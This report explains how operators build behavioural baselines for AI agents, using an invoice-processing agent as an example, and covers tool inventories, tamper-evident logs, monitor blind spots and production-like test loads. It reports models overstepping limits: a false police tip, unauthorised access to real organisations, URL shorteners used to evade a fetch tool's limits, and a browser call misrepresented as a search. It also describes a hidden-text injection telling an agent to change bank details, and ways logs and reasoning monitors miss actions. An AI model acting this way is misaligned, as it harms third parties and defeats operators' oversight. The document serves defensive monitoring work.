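# Behavioural baselines for AI agents: covering tools, APIs and data sources under realistic load

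## What a behavioural baseline is and what it is used for

A behavioural baseline for an AI agent is a statistical description of how the agent normally acts in one configuration: which tools it calls, how often, in what order and on what data. Operators compare the agent's later behaviour with this baseline. A large difference may mean that a component has broken, that the agent's behaviour has changed permanently (drift), or that somebody else has taken control of the agent. The difference may also come from legitimate behaviour, such as extra work during a busy week, in which case any alert it triggers is a false alarm.

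In this report, an agent is a language model that pursues a task over several steps by calling tools. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with cyber security agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes such a system as a model with external tools and data sources, memory and planning workflows. A tool is a function outside the model that the model can invoke, such as one that sends an email or posts an entry to a ledger. Many tools do little more than pass requests to an API (application programming interface), the fixed set of requests that a program accepts from other programs, so APIs count as tools. A data source is something the agent reads, such as a database or a mailbox. Data sources belong in a baseline because what the agent reads becomes part of the model's input, and an attacker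 can plant instructions in it.

A task is one assignment from start to finish, and each task counts as one observation. A task's trace is the ordered record of the agent's steps, its tool calls, and each call's arguments and results.

### An example agent

Suppose a company has an agent that processes supplier invoices, 200 of them a day, each one a task. The agent is invented but ordinary. Its configuration lists eight tools, which do the following:

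- extract the figures from an invoice
- match them against the purchase order
- post the invoice to the ledger
- schedule the payment
- email the supplier
- request a refund
- change the bank details on a supplier's record
- book accruals, the entries for goods that have arrived before their invoice

Its four data sources are the invoice mailbox, the purchase-order database, the supplier register and the contract archive. The agent has twelve declared tools and data sources in total, though it may be able to reach more.

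For a routine invoice, the trace would show the agent reading a message in the mailbox, extracting the amount, reading the order, matching the two, posting the invoice and scheduling the payment. A single trace may not be typical, but a few thousand show how the agent normally handles an invoice.

They show much less about the rare tools. The agent uses the refund tool in 0.5% of tasks, about once a day. It uses the tool for changing bank details in 0.1%, about once every five days, and the accrual tool only at month-end. A thief would want the bank-details tool most, and staff hardly ever see it in use.

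### Baseline, permission list and benchmark score

A permission list sets out what an agent may do. A baseline records what it does, which is usually a good deal less. One of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios shows why the difference matters. An organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install software patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch and, while it is at it, to clean up the firewall logs. The agent does both, because its permissions allow both. A check against the permission list would find nothing wrong, whereas a baseline of an agent that had only ever installed patches would mark the deletion as new. (The better remedy is to take away the permission. A baseline is for the access that the agent needs and could misuse.)

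A benchmark score measures how well an agent does on a set of test tasks. The invoice agent could start reading the contract archive for every test invoice and still handle 98 out of 100 correctly, as before. Its score would stay the same despite a change in behaviour that somebody should investigate.

A baseline records how an agent behaved, whether or not that behaviour was acceptable. If the agent overpaid one supplier throughout the observation window (the period from which the baseline is computed), the overpayments are part of the baseline. The term can be confusing because the Australian Signals Directorate also recommends comparing an agent's current objectives with "approved baseline specifications", which people write and sign. An observed baseline has similar standing only after someone has read it and agreed that the behaviour in it is acceptable.

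The most direct use of a baseline is to alert operators to unusual behaviour. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends monitoring agents as they run, using "rules or behavioural baselines" to detect unusual patterns and trigger alerts or pauses. It also advises operators to keep a way of rolling a system back to known-good behaviour, and to use continuous evaluation to decide when to widen an agent's scope or reduce its autonomy. Operators need some record of the agent's past behaviour to do either.

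A survey by the research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises have seen AI agents act out of scope (Mascellino, 2026). But a baseline catches an out-of-scope action only if the action is also unusual for that agent, so an agent that has overstepped since its first day looks normal.

### Where the idea comes from, and why agents fit it badly

Security software tracked the normal behaviour of people and machines long before there were AI agents to monitor. This practice, called user and entity behaviour analytics, records patterns such as when and where an employee signs in, or how much data a server sends at night, and flags departures from them. It is valuable because, as Pogorelec (2026) points out in *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior*, a sign-in outside someone's usual pattern can draw attention even if the password is right.

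The method also has trouble with human users. A healthcare security leader in Pogorelec's article describes authorised users who might log in to the organisation's systems several times in three months and then not again for six months or a year. Software that treats a return after a long absence as suspicious will flag people who are doing their jobs. The invoice agent's accrual tool poses the same problem on a smaller scale.

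Vendors are now applying the method to agents. Exabeam, which makes such software, says it was the first to do so, according to BetaNews' *Exabeam delivers greater insight into behavior of AI agents*. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association that publishes security guidance, argued in an April 2026 paper that the method suits agents poorly, and gave four reasons.

**Short-lived identities.** Behaviour analytics attaches a history to an account, but an agent's account may exist for only one job. In Pogorelec's article, a software company's security chief gives the example of AI activity that lasted 30 seconds on a virtual machine. A security team may see the network traffic from such activity but struggle to tell which agent produced it. The natural fix is to attach the baseline to the agent's configuration (its model, instructions and tools), so that every short-lived copy adds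 to one record. This works only if the logs show which configuration each copy was running.

The Australian Signals Directorate warns that an agent may act differently on prompts that look identical, because the model's output is partly random and its context and surroundings vary. A baseline therefore has to consist of frequencies and ranges rather than a script of correct steps, which means it takes many more observations to establish.

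**Broad legitimate access.** Another of the Australian Signals Directorate's scenarios resembles the invoice agent. An organisation gives an agent wide access to financial systems, email and contracts so that it can handle procurement approvals and vendor communications, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's privileges, alters contracts and approves payments. The audit logs look legitimate because the attacker acted under a trusted identity. A baseline might have helped detect the attack if the payments differed from the agent's usual ones in size, timing or recipient, but probably not if the attacker imitated those carefully.

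Some harm is visible only in a sequence of actions. The invoice agent's work includes reading a supplier's record, changing the bank details and scheduling a payment. But when it takes these three steps in a row and the mailbox contains no request from the supplier, the sequence looks like payment fraud. A monitor that only counts calls to each tool cannot distinguish this sequence from normal work.

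Sequences seem to be the hardest of these problems. Labels in the logs can fix the identity problem, and more data helps with variability. But eight tools allow 512 different sequences of three calls, and most will never occur in any practical observation window. Some of the missing sequences are harmless and others are thefts, but their absence from the logs does not show which. At the least, a baseline has to be built from whole traces, because call counts do not preserve order.

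### Four tiers of autonomy

How much an unusual sequence matters depends partly on whether a person sees it before it takes effect. In March 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance published a draft Agentic Profile that sorts agents into four autonomy tiers on this basis. At Tier 1 a human approves every action. At Tier 4 human involvement is minimal. Tiers 2 and 3 lie between, with more of the agent's actions going ahead unapproved at each step up. For the invoice agent, the ladder might look like this:

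| Tier | What the invoice agent might do without asking | What a clerk might still approve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Every action |
| 2 | Match and post invoices | Payments, refunds, accruals, changes of bank details |
| 3 | Also schedule payments and book accruals | Refunds and changes of bank details |
| 4 | Everything | Nothing in advance; the clerk reads reports afterwards |

The table's entries are illustrative and are not the Profile's own wording. They show that the tier depends on the arrangement around the agent. The same model with the same eight tools can be in any of the four tiers, and its owner can move it between them in an afternoon by changing the approval settings.

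The Agentic Profile is a draft proposal from the Alliance's AI-assisted research series. It is not a standard from NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, although NIST also uses the word "profile" for adaptations of its own frameworks. Nor is it part of NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative, announced in February 2026, which aims to foster industry-led technical standards and protocols for agents. A company can borrow the Profile's tiers because they are useful, but it cannot cite them as proof that it has met an official requirement.

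The Profile says baselines should be "established during controlled deployment testing" and names five metrics to track. A baseline set before the agent is allowed to operate freely can protect the company from the first day. But it may not reflect how the agent behaves outside the test. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents built on language models may change their behaviour during an evaluation.

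### How many organisations keep one

The best recent figures come from a survey that the security firm Abnormal AI published in November 2026. According to Pogorelec, 76.2% of respondents said their organisations keep baselines for user sign-ins and authentication. The share was roughly half for AI agents, API integrations and service accounts (the accounts that software uses to run routine jobs).

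Respondents also rated how well their organisations could establish and maintain baselines for agents. Nearly half answered "not at all effective", about two in five chose "very" or "extremely" effective, and only about one in seven fell in between, which is unusual for a self-assessment. This may be because most of those who answered "not at all" have no baseline for agents, in which case the two findings largely reflect the same thing. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) gives the exact figure for "not at all effective" as 46% and describes these security professionals as "unable to establish safe baselines", which is a somewhat stronger claim than that they rated their own effectiveness low.

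About 72% of respondents said their organisations were better prepared to detect unusual behaviour from non-human identities (the accounts that software uses) than from people, yet they report baselines for people's sign-ins far more often than for agents or service accounts. They may have been thinking of something like a backup job that runs at the same hour every night, which is easy to monitor without much of a baseline. Confidence in monitoring such jobs may not carry over to an agent that chooses its own steps.

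Abnormal AI has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells baselines and benefits from reports that buyers cannot make their own. A month before the survey came out, *Abnormal AI expands security suite with five products* (Lagonsin, 2026) reported that the firm was adding a product called AI Agent Security to a suite that runs on its behavioural monitoring platform. This is not a reason to discard the survey's figures. Of the two main ones, "roughly half" seems more reliable because it concerns a practice rather than respondents' sense of their own competence, although they may have counted anything from a full statistical model to a chart that someone glances at once a week.

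Pogorelec reports that 43% of the survey's respondents named AI agents as the area where their organisations would spend the most on behavioural monitoring over the next two years. API integrations came second, chosen by less than a third as many respondents. Many of these organisations will therefore soon have to decide what a baseline must contain and how long to spend collecting it.

### Two rules

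Two simple rules would settle much of that decision, if they hold.

1. **Coverage of declared tools and data sources is the least a baseline must have.** Coverage is the share of them that the operators have observed often enough to describe their normal use. For the invoice agent, this means that a baseline without the bank-details tool is unfinished, however many thousand routine invoices it contains.
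2. **The observation window should lengthen with the agent's autonomy.** The thought behind it is that at Tier 1 a clerk stands between a strange action and its consequences, while at Tier 4 the baseline may be the only thing that notices in time.

Both are plausible, but the invoice agent is a difficult case for both. Its configuration may not list everything it can reach, and a tool that runs once in a thousand tasks is hard to observe often enough. Suppliers change banks at the same rate whether or not a clerk approves the change, so moving the agent from Tier 1 to Tier 4 makes a sparse record of the bank-details tool riskier without changing how many days the window needs to be.

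## List what the agent can reach and check that the logs show it

Coverage is the share of the agent's reachable tools and data sources that the operators have observed, so calculating it requires a complete inventory. Suppose the invoice agent can reach seventeen tools and data sources but its configuration lists only twelve. The operators could observe all twelve and report full coverage without knowing what the agent normally does with the other five. They need to write the inventory and test it against what the agent can actually call and read before they collect any observations.

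### The declared list

The configuration gives the names. For each one, the operators should add its owner, the credential the agent uses, whether the agent reads, writes or executes through it, and whether anyone can undo the effects. The invoice agent's list might look like this:

| Entry | Owner | Credential | Access | Can someone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extract figures | Finance IT | Extraction server account | Executes | Not always |
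| Match to purchase order | Procurement | Order database account | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| Post invoice | Accounts | Ledger account | Writes | Yes, with a reversing entry |
| Schedule payment | Treasury | Bank portal key | Writes | Until the bank sends the money |
| Email supplier | Accounts | Mailbox account | Writes | No |
| Request refund | Accounts | Ledger account | Writes | Yes, by withdrawing the request |
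| Change bank details | Procurement | Supplier register account | Writes | Yes, but not payments already sent |
| Book accruals | Accounts | Ledger account | Writes | Yes, with a reversing entry |
| Invoice mailbox | Accounts | Mailbox account | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| Purchase-order database | Procurement | Order database account | Reads | Nothing to undo |
| Supplier register | Procurement | Supplier register account | Reads | Nothing to undo |
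| Contract archive | Legal | Archive account | Reads | Nothing to undo |

"Executes" means that the agent runs code. In this example, the extraction tool is a Python interpreter, and the model writes a short script for each invoice layout. The tool is therefore the most open-ended entry on the list, although its name sounds harmless.

The owner can say whether an odd call was legitimate and knows when the tool is about to change. The credential column is useful because the twelve entries share seven credentials. Three tools use the ledger account, so if a log shows only the account, the operators can't tell which of the three the agent used. They can use the last column to work out how quickly they need to notice a mistake. If the bank sends payments at five o'clock, a weekly review of the logs will find a bad payment too late to stop it.

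### Comparing it with what is reachable

The agent may be able to reach more than its configuration declares, and there are four places to look for the difference.

Credentials often permit more than the tool that uses them. The posting tool can only post, but its ledger account may also have the right to delete entries. Operators should get the list of rights from the system that issued the credential, since the tool's description will not mention the extra ones. These matter most when the agent can get hold of the credential itself, for instance from a file that the Python interpreter can read. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic asks outside testers to keep API keys outside the environment in which the model runs.

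Somebody should test the network routes by trying to connect from the agent's own machine to an outside address and to internal systems the agent has no reason to use. A configuration file that forbids these connections is evidence that its author meant to block them, but they may still work.

An agent can also hand work to other agents, known as sub-agents, which extends its reach to whatever they can reach. If the invoice agent can pass disputed invoices to a procurement agent that edits contracts, it can in effect get a contract edited, so the inventory should list the sub-agent's tools as well as its name.

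Tool servers are programs that offer tools to any agent that connects to them. An agent using the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such servers, requests a list of tools from the server, and the server's operator can change that list without changing the agent's configuration. If the agent's operators save a dated copy of the list, with each tool's description and parameters, they can compare later versions against it.

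For the invoice agent, suppose the comparison turns up five extras:

- the right to delete ledger entries
- a payroll mailbox that the mailbox account also opens
- an open route from the extraction server to the internet
- the contract-editing tool of the procurement agent
- a "create supplier" tool that the register's server has added since the configuration was written

For each one, the company must either remove the access or declare it and observe it like the rest. It has no use for any of the five, so it removes them and repeats the tests to check that they are gone, which brings the total back to twelve.

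A test of this kind can prove that a route is open but may miss others, so the reachable list is always a lower bound. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw. For high-risk tests, Anthropic asks its partners to have the model itself analyse the environment's configuration and then try to escape, under close human supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. This is probably excessive for an invoice agent with one interpreter and no route to the internet, but operators should put less trust in a list that only people have tested as models become more capable.

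### Browsers and code interpreters

Even a correct list can be nearly useless if one of its entries is a browser. In July 2026, during an automated test, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model's job was to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Its instructions ruled out logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but in Anthropic's words they "did not rule out form submissions". Listing "browser" in an inventory would have been accurate, and a count of browser calls would have shown nothing odd, because reading a page and sending a tip to the police both use the browser.

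The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, had a similar but larger incident when it tested Claude Mythos 5's hacking abilities. It had deliberately given the model internet access, so nobody was mistaken about what the model could reach. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of the 43 runs, the model still took actions outside the intended scope that affected real people and organisations.

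Operators can fix this by breaking such an entry into parts they can count. For a browser, a part can be a domain together with what the agent does there, so reading pages on a supplier's site is one part and submitting a form on the same site is another. For a code interpreter or a command line, the parts are the programs the agent runs, the folders where it reads and writes files, and the addresses it connects to.

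The parts counted in the baseline have to be the right size, which for the invoice agent's files is about a folder. The agent opens about 200 new files a day, each with its own name, so every invoice would look new if the baseline counted file names. If it counted whole disks, a script that read the payroll folder would look normal. The extraction tool then has three parts: running the PDF-reading library, reading from the incoming-invoices folder, and writing to the results folder. Everything else goes into a fourth count, "other", whose expected value is zero.

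These counts should come from the operating system, which can record each program started, file opened and connection made. The script's text is a poor substitute because a script can compute a file's path while it runs, so someone reading the code afterwards may not be able to tell which file it opened.

For web requests, the log needs to record the final address as well as the one the agent asked for. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used URL shortening services to get around limits in its page-fetching tool. A log of requested domains would show only the shortening service.

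### What each record must contain

The list is only useful if each logged call can be matched to an entry on it. *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (Sharif, 2026), an Internet-Draft dated 15 April, is the most detailed public proposal for a log that allows this. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. This draft is the work of a single author at a security company and is not a standard, but its event fields make a decent checklist.

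The draft requires ten fields in every event. Several of them identify the event and put it in order, and the last, the payload, holds whatever is specific to that type of event. The name of the tool, its arguments and the outcome appear only in an example of a payload. A behavioural baseline cannot do without them, and it needs some further fields that the draft does not make mandatory. For one change of bank details by the invoice agent, the full record might be:

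| What to record | In the AEBA draft | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Format version and unique event ID | Mandatory | Version 1.0, followed by a random code |
| Agent, and the machine it ran on | Mandatory | Invoice agent, server 3 |
| Time, in whole seconds | Mandatory | 9 March, 14:02:11 |
| Sequence number | Mandatory | 5,310 |
| Hash of the previous event | Mandatory | 64 characters |
| Type and category of event | Mandatory | Tool call, in the category "tool" |
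| Tool, arguments, outcome, duration | In an example payload only | Change bank details; supplier 4471; succeeded; 0.4 seconds |
| Task | Not mandatory | Invoice 20817 |
| Configuration | Not mandatory | Version 12 of the model, instructions and tool list |
| What the call actually touched | Not mandatory | Supplier register, record 4471 |
| Who approved it | Not mandatory | The clerk on duty |

The missing task field is the most serious gap. Without it, operators cannot reassemble calls into traces, and a fraudulent change of bank details followed by a payment looks like ordinary calls among the day's thousand or so. The omission is also odd because the draft's minimal baseline includes cost per task, which operators cannot calculate without that field.

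The sequence number and the hash expose missing records. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data, and it changes completely if the data changes at all. Each event includes the hash of the one before it. If someone deletes event 5,310, the numbers jump from 5,309 to 5,311. If they renumber the later events to hide the gap, the hashes no longer match. Each event also has a digital signature, so an outsider without the signing key cannot write a valid new chain.

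This protects records that once existed, but an action that nobody logged leaves no gap in the numbering. Deleting the most recent events also leaves no gap until a new event arrives. An attacker who controls the signing key can produce a false chain in which every link is correct. Each agent has its own numbering, so if the company runs five copies of the invoice agent at once, they must either share one counter or have separate identities, with a configuration field to link their records.

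Logging full arguments and results can fill a log with personal data. Sharif recommends hashing identifiers that are needed only to show that two records concern the same thing. For the invoice agent, hashed bank account numbers would show that two suppliers suddenly had the same account, without the log storing the number. The hash should include a secret key, because account numbers are short enough that a thief could otherwise hash every possible one and look for a match.

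### Three places to log, and how to reconcile them

The company can record the agent's calls in the agent's software, at a tool gateway (a program that every tool call must pass through) or on the network.

| Where | What the log shows | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The agent | The task, the order of the calls, the model's stated reasons | What a script does once it is running; anything a compromised agent leaves out |
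| A tool gateway | Tool, arguments, result and credential for each call | Calls that go around the gateway; what happens inside an interpreter |
| The network | Destination, time and size of each connection | Local files; usually the content, because of encryption |

The agent's log is the most detailed of the three and the only one that contains the model's reasoning, but it is also the least independent. After the incidents described below, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness. They would have caught most of the incidents but missed the one involving Mythos 5, because the model kept writing that its surroundings were simulated and the monitor accepted this. A network log doesn't have this weakness, because it shows the same outside address whatever the model writes.

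For most agents, the gateway's log is the best basis for the baseline. The agent's log supplies the task, and the network's log serves as a check. A gateway can record every field in the table above if the agent passes it the task number, and it can keep recording when the agent has a fault.

Reconciling two logs means matching them call by call and explaining any call that appears in only one. Suppose that on one day the agent's log contains 1,204 calls and the gateway's contains 1,209, and that 1,200 of them match. The nine calls that only the gateway recorded are the urgent ones, because the agent's logging may have crashed for a few seconds or somebody else may be using the agent's credentials. The four that only the agent recorded more likely failed before they reached the gateway.

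The company can use the same numbers to estimate roughly how many calls both logs missed. Among the calls in the agent's log, the gateway missed 4 for every 1,200 it caught. If it missed calls at the same rate among those absent from the agent's log, where it caught nine, then both logs missed about 9 × 4 ÷ 1,200, or 0.03 calls. The company could conclude that the two logs together contain practically every call.

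But this holds only if the two logs fail independently. A Python script that connects straight to the internet is missing from both for the same reason, and the estimate would stay at 0.03 however many times that happened. The network log has the least detail, but it is worth having because it records these connections. Any connection from the extraction server that matches no call at the gateway shows that there is a way around the gateway. To attribute the connection to the agent, the company has to give the agent a network address that nothing else uses.

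The systems the agent reaches keep records too. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the Philadelphia police learned of the false tip only when Anthropic told them, then found it in their website's records, marked as spam. For the invoice agent, the obvious outside record is the bank statement, which the company presumably reconciles already.

### Anthropic's evaluation incidents

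In 2026 Anthropic found that its own list of what its models could reach was wrong. It had been testing Claude models' ability to carry out cyberattacks by having them retrieve a hidden piece of data from a simulated network. The prompts said the model had no internet access, but it did have access in some environments built by an outside partner, Irregular. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misconfiguration that neither company knew about, and reports that models gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

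The declared list of outside destinations was empty, but the model could reach the whole internet. The prompt contained the same error, so the model had the same wrong inventory as the people running the test. Anthropic now asks testers to write limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as statements about the environment, which may be false.

An empty list is the easiest to check. No outside connections were expected apart from the link to the model itself, so a single line in a network log showing any other connection would have been enough to expose the mistake, without a baseline. Anthropic acknowledged that checking every internet path beforehand and monitoring the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. It had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence, and it generally ran automated reviews afterwards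 on just a sample of the evaluation transcripts. It has since asked its partners to verify the isolation before every evaluation.

Transcripts of the runs existed. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic began a review of 141,006 runs, and by the next day it had identified all three incidents. The earliest dated from April. In a follow-up letter to Anthropic, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, members of Congress put the delay in detection at roughly three months. Anthropic had reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

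The review's own inventory was incomplete. It covered the runs in which Anthropic believed Claude could have obtained internet access, and it relied on AI agents to search the transcripts because there were so many and the company wanted to disclose quickly. Anthropic later reported that the review had missed a set of transcripts from runs in which Claude also had access. It found them in August while gathering material for METR, a nonprofit evaluator that was going to investigate independently. They included a fourth incident, from January 2026, that had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

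Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, over 3,000 times as many as before, including training runs, logs of sub-agents and many evaluations unrelated to cybersecurity. It first filtered for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 2% of the total, for Claude to review. The search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

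The second search was better designed as well as bigger, because it looked for evidence of access instead of relying on a belief about which runs had it. It still depended on what the transcripts contained. If a script had connected to an outside server without printing the address, the first pass might have found nothing, but a network log would have shown the connection.

The false tip to the Philadelphia police took less time to surface. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's False Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), from a machine-run site that audits news coverage, traces the dates to the police statement, which attributes to Anthropic both 18 July, the date of the tip, and 28 September, apparently the day the company found it. Those dates are 72 days apart, which matches the reported gap between the action and its discovery, though that figure does not seem to be Anthropic's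 own. Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, nine days after the apparent discovery. The notification date also appears in CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

Delays this long harm the baseline as well as the people affected. Sharif recommends computing an agent's long-term baseline from a 90-day window. If operators take 72 days to find a bad action, the baseline may have treated it as normal for more than two months. They then have to remove its traces from the data and recompute the baseline.

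## Run the agent under a load that resembles production

The baseline depends on the tasks the agent receives as much as on the agent itself. Suppose the company tests its invoice agent on 200 clean PDFs, one at a time, with tools that respond immediately. The log would be accurate, but in its first busy week of real work the agent would retry failed calls, question odd amounts and email suppliers far more often than in the baseline, and the operators would spend the week dismissing false alarms.

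A production-representative load is a stream of tasks and conditions that matches real use in mix, volume, data and faults. For an agent that processes invoices, each kind of invoice and each kind of fault should occur about as often as it will in production, but the individual invoices don't have to be the same.

Few companies seem to have a test load that resembles production. *AlphaEval* (2026) surveyed 27 companies with AI products and found that about 70% relied on developers to do the testing as a side task, and 63% had low confidence that model updates improved their products. It also turned work from seven companies into 94 test tasks, keeping the original ambiguous instructions and mixed file types. The best agent scored 64.41 on average. Models have improved since the paper appeared in April, but companies still give their agents vague instructions.

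### What has to match

The company can find its task mix by counting its invoices of each type. Suppose 80% are routine, 15% are disputed and 5% come from abroad. For a disputed invoice, the agent usually checks the contract archive and then sends the supplier a question. It rarely does this for a routine invoice, so the mix largely determines how often the agent uses those tools.

Hourly volume matters as well as daily volume. If 200 test invoices arrive evenly over eight hours, the agent gets one every 2.4 minutes. If 60 of the 200 arrive between eight and nine on a Monday in production, several copies of the agent have to work at once, and two of them may try to update the same supplier's record. The bank portal may also reject requests above its rate limit, the number it accepts in a given time. Test invoices sent at an even rate would never produce either problem.

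The state of the data affects how much checking the agent does. A test register of fifty suppliers with distinct names gives it no reason to make extra checks. The real register may contain two firms called Northgate, partly delivered orders, and a tax number typed into the address field. The calls the agent makes to resolve these problems are part of its normal behaviour.

Some agents keep notes between tasks. After three months, the invoice agent may have noted that a certain supplier always ships in two batches, so it no longer opens the contract to find out why an invoice covers half the order. A test that starts with an empty memory will show more contract reads than production would. Testing last year's invoices with today's memory can cause the opposite error, because the notes may already contain the answers. The memory should date from the same time as the tasks. If an agent is new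 and has no memory to copy, its operators have to let one build up and leave the earliest tasks out of the baseline.

The agent's users are harder to reproduce. Testers often have a second language model play them. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 such simulators with 451 real people on τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks for agents. The simulators created an "easy mode" that raised the agents' success rates. They also gave uniformly positive feedback, while the real people expressed some dissatisfaction.

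*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated users with real participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria on τ-bench's retail tasks. The simulated users made agents look too good on moderately difficult tasks and too bad on hard ones. They were the poorest substitutes for speakers of Indian English and African American Vernacular English. No single correction factor would fix these errors, so the company would do better to use real emails from past disputes, in which a supplier may answer a question about quantities with a complaint about late payment.

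The load should also include blurred scans, empty attachments and duplicate invoices, at roughly the rate the real mailbox receives them. It should include hostile input too, such as an invoice with a line of white text telling the agent to change the bank details. If the agent ignores the line, its trace shows normal behaviour and can go into the baseline. If the agent obeys, the company has found a vulnerability and must keep the trace out. Testers should label the hostile tasks beforehand, in a record the agent can't read, because a successful attack may leave a trace that looks ordinary.

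### What faults and new wording do to an agent

*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) measured the effect of two of these conditions, varied wording and failing tools. Its 20 tasks are split evenly among scheduling, travel booking, customer support and online retail. Gupta ran them with Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o, using two agent designs for each model. A ReAct agent alternates between reasoning and tool calls, and a Reflexion agent also reflects on its failures before trying again. Each agent attempted each task twice at each of three levels of rewording, both with and without injected faults, for 480 runs per model. Another 320 runs tested different kinds of fault separately, bringing the total to 1,280.

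The rewording left the goal of each task unchanged. Light rewording swapped synonyms, changed date formats and reordered the requirements. Medium rewording added irrelevant details, paraphrases and corrections halfway through. A run counted as a success if the data ended up in the right state, whatever route the agent took.

Gemini 2.0 Flash succeeded in 96.9% of 160 runs with the original wording and 88.1% of 160 runs at the medium level, so failures rose from 5 to 19. GPT-4o's results were similar. Such a rise would be unlikely to occur by chance if the runs were independent, but they were repeats of the same 20 tasks, so a few awkward tasks may account for much of it.

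Of the faults that Gupta tested separately, rate limits had the largest effect, though the evidence for the ranking is thin. Agents succeeded in 93.75% of runs when rate limits were the only fault, 96.25% with a mixture of faults, 97.5% with incomplete responses and 98.75% with timeouts. Each condition had 80 runs, so the counts were 75, 77, 78 and 79 successes, and a repeat of the experiment could easily change the order. (Gupta also gives 84.0% for rewording and faults combined, which does not correspond to any whole number of successes at that setting.) More usefully, Gupta reports that agents that hit a rate limit tended to abandon the task instead of trying again.

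For a baseline, the number of calls matters more than the success rate. After a fault, ReAct agents made 1.2 extra calls on average and Reflexion agents made 1.8. The invoice agent makes about 1,200 calls a day. If 5% of them failed and each failure led to 1.2 extra calls, the agent would make 72 more calls a day, a 6% rise, with many of them in the busiest hour. Both of Gupta's models are old, and a current one would probably recover from more faults, but it would still need extra calls to do so.

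Gupta's medium fault setting makes 17.5% of tool calls fail. This is a stress test, useful for finding out whether an agent can cope with failures. A load that resembles production should instead use the failure rate and delays from the gateway's log, even if only one call in a hundred fails. Otherwise the baseline will include constant retries as normal behaviour, and nobody will notice when the ledger is breaking down.

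### Where to get the load

The company can get the load in five ways. In a shadow run, the agent works on live tasks but its actions have no effect. A sandbox is a separate copy of the systems the agent uses.

| Source | What it reproduces | What it distorts | Privacy cost | Safety cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replayed past tasks | Real invoices in their real mix | Tool results, once the agent takes a new step; anything that has changed since | Old invoices and emails sit in a test system | Low with simulated tools, high with live ones |
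| Shadow run | Today's mix, volume and data | Everything that would have followed from an action | A second system reads live data | Low if the gateway stops every write |
| Sandbox seeded from production data | Actions and their consequences inside the copy | Delays, rate limits, other people's reactions | A second copy of the company's records | Low if the isolation works |
| Small share of live traffic | Real conditions and consequences | Volume; rare tasks hardly appear | Little beyond normal operation | Real mistakes, though few |
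| Live work with human approval | Real tasks, tools and replies | Timing, and whatever follows a refusal | Approvers see more records | Depends on how carefully people check |

OpenAI tested replay in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. The researchers cut conversations off after a user's message, had a newer model write the next answer, and used the results to predict how often that model would misbehave after release. OpenAI's shorter account of the same work, *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), puts the typical error at a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means an estimate of 15 or about 7 in 100,000.

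Some predictions were much worse. In "calculator hacking", a model uses its browser as a calculator while presenting the action as a search. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.4, but the actual rate in production was 35.2. To find the cause, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own production conversations with GPT-5.4. The model and the conversations were the same as in production, so any remaining difference came from the test environment. The environment caused most of the largest errors. Without the error it introduced, the worst prediction would have been off by a factor of about 2.5.

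The company can check its own replay the same way, by giving last week's invoices to last week's agent and comparing the tool calls with last week's log. If the agent emails suppliers in 9% of replayed tasks but did so in 6% of the real ones, and the difference is too large to be chance, the company should fix the replay before computing a baseline from it.

Tools usually cause the most trouble when replaying an agent's run. If the recorded agent read the purchase order but the replayed one asks for the contract, the recording has no contract to return. *The Replay Gap* (2026) found that scoring a change of model against recorded steps, which works for single answers, does not work for agents. Once the replayed agent takes a different step, the rest of the recording follows from a step it didn't take. A live tool could supply the contract, but it could also pay the invoice a second time.

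Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 traces from coding agents that OpenAI's staff had used. They then showed a judging model one real and one simulated ending and asked it to pick the real one. When the simulator had little information, the judge picked the simulated ending 11.6% of the time. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, once the simulator had the original trace, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some services. The result is impressive, but it depended on having the full state of the code. The invoice agent's simulator would likewise need dated copies of the ledger and the supplier register.

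How far back to sample is a matter of judgement. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates often varied more within one ChatGPT deployment than between consecutive deployments, so they suggested using the most recent conversations. But an accounts department works on a monthly cycle, and last week's invoices may not include any from month-end.

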